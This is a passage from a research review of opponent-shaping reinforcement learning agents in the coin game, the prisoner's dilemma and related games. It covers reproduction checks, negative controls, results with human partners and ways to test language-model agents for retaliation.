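| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3.79 | 3.36 | 2.49 |

In all three games, DUOS cooperated with other DUOS agents, including ones from separate training runs, and earned more than naive learners. This is fairly good evidence that a pattern of behaviour can persist when the payoffs change. The cooperation didn't extend to every partner. In Chicken, Shaper and M-FOS rarely swerved and DUOS didn't give way to them either, so it earned only 0.07 per round against Shaper and 0.11 against M-FOS. Lee and colleagues did not run a comparable transfer test with the coin game, for which they trained a different form of the rule.

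### Reproduction checks and negative controls

A claim about a method also requires that other researchers can produce the same kind of agent. Before their tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the methods they planned to include. They wrote down nearly all the checks and pass marks in advance. These are the checks most relevant here:

| Method and setup | Game | Runs that passed |
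|---|---|---|
| LOQA, paper's settings | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 |
| LOQA, released code's settings | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 |
| Reciprocator, paper's formula | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 8 |
| Reciprocator, released code | Prisoner's dilemma | 8 of 8 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | Coin game | 2 of 3 |
| M-FOS in self-play | Coin game | 1 of 3 |

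Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment from their tournaments because of these failures. The failures cast some doubt on the two methods, but the number of runs was small. LOQA passed one of three runs, so its true success rate with the paper's settings could still be as high as about 86%, by the same 95% standard as the earlier bounds. Advantage Alignment's could be as high as about 39%, if all six of its runs count as tests of the same thing.

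The published code for Advantage Alignment does not include the prisoner's dilemma experiment, and a version adapted from the code for other environments failed to reproduce the result. Lee and colleagues therefore rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. Because the Advantage Alignment paper doesn't list its payoffs, Lee and colleagues ran three seeds with the payoffs used for LOLA, POLA and LOQA, and three with 1.5 added to every payoff. A mistake in the rebuilt code or the wrong payoffs could explain the failures.

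Neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment had a coin-game check. In the league results, their agents cooperated with themselves and lost little to always-defect. Those results still stand, but this work does not independently confirm them.

The formula in the Reciprocator paper failed every time, while the released code passed every time. The name "Reciprocator" therefore refers to two agents that behave differently, and anyone who reports a disposition for it should specify which version they tested.

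#### A control that also passed

In the coin game, Lee and colleagues checked whether Reciprocator makes a naive learner cooperate more. They required the learner's own-colour rate to reach 0.52 in at least three of four runs and to average at least 0.56. The rate reached 0.52 in all four runs and averaged 0.617. As a control, they trained pairs of naive learners without Reciprocator. The rate in these runs should have stayed at or below 0.52, but it was 0.473 in one and 0.531 in the other. Because the second control run also met the threshold for a single run, Lee and colleagues call the check uninformative.

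The average with Reciprocator was still higher than in either control, which suggests there may be a real effect. But two control runs are too few to estimate well how much the rate varies by chance, and the two differed by 0.058. Without the controls, the researchers would have recorded a clear success.

Tests of retaliation need negative controls. The tester should run the full procedure on agents known not to retaliate, including a scripted cooperator, a script that always takes the nearest coin, and several pairs of naive learners. If any of them pass, the pass mark is too low or the test is measuring something else, such as the positions of the coins.

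### Other grid games

The coin game may itself be a poor guide to other games. Khan and colleagues trained separate Shaper agents for the coin game and for their larger grid game based on the prisoner's dilemma, which belongs to a family called "in the Matrix". The table gives average rewards per episode, with the naive learner's second:

| Pair | Coin game | Prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix" |
|---|---|---|
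| Shaper and a naive learner | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| Two naive learners trained together | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the coin game, Shaper gained at its partner's expense. In the other game, both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners. A researcher who had seen only the coin-game result would probably have expected Shaper to exploit its partner in both games. A separate agent was trained for each game, so the comparison shows how the method's results vary between games, but not how one trained agent would behave if moved from one to the other.

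The meaning of a coin pickup also changes. Early in its time with a new partner, Shaper collected almost all the coins in the "in the Matrix" game, especially those that make a player more likely to defect. Khan and colleagues found that this left mostly cooperative coins for the partner, which then learned to cooperate more. In the end, about 40% of Shaper's coins and 60% of its partner's were cooperative, compared with about 10% for naive learners. A tester who counted Shaper's early pickups as defections would wrongly think it was becoming hostile.

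Khan and colleagues also paired shaping agents with each other after training them only with naive learners. In the same game, Good Shepherd agents earned nothing with each other, but one earned 20.23 when paired with Shaper, which earned 28.61. M-FOS earned 16.25 with a copy of itself and 5.08 with Shaper. These averages come from only five seeds, but the differences are large. Testing Good Shepherd only with copies of itself would have been very misleading about how it does with other agents.

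### Human partners

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* reports an experiment in which 501 people played Coins, a version of the coin game, with trained agents. Two of the four agents were trained for their own reward and two for a more equal split of rewards. In each pair, one agent played normally and the other had half of its actions replaced with random ones.

In the first of three studies, 101 people played three one-minute episodes with each agent and earned $0.10 per point. They rated the agents trained for a more equal split as much warmer and preferred them to the selfish agents. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that acted at random half the time, which probably stole less effectively. In the third study, people could choose to play again with the same agent or play alone, and their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores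 did.

People can therefore tell cooperative agents from selfish ones after a few minutes of play. The ratings don't show whether people could tell an unconditional cooperator from a reciprocator, since a person who never stole from the agent couldn't see the difference. Researchers could examine what the agents did after people took their coins, but the games were short. About nine coins of the agent's colour appeared per episode, so each person could steal at most about 27 coins from each agent across all their episodes.

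The second and third studies added 2 points to both players' rewards for every pickup, to avoid negative scores. The paper treats this as the same dilemma, which is correct for a coin that somebody will collect anyway. But if nobody else would have collected the partner's coin before the episode ended, taking it adds 3 points to the joint total instead of subtracting 1. A mismatched pickup late in the game is therefore weaker evidence of selfishness than in the original game.

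### Language-model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues had their agents play only matrix games, with other language models that were learning at the same time. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The scores therefore show how each shaper treated the partner it had trained with, not how it would treat a scripted partner.

The shapers that reached mutual cooperation might cooperate with anyone, since cooperation had become their best outcome, or only with partners that cooperate back. These scores can't distinguish the two, but tests with scripted partners would. A tester could freeze one of these shapers and pair it first with a partner that always defects, then with one that cooperates except for a single defection. The shapers from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma would probably look like unconditional defectors by the end of training, because a score of 3.96 leaves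 little room for cooperation. But earlier in training they had cooperated enough to keep their partners cooperating, which a test of the final agent would not reveal.

Language models also respond to features of a test that a coin-game network never sees. Garcia Segura and colleagues created partners with different starting policies by changing only the labels for the two moves, which varied the untrained model's initial probability of cooperating from about 75% to about 25%. A tester should therefore repeat each provocation with several pairs of labels. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 2% of the models' actions were not legal moves. The researchers excluded these rounds from their results, but a tester measuring retaliation should report them separately, in case they become more common after a betrayal.
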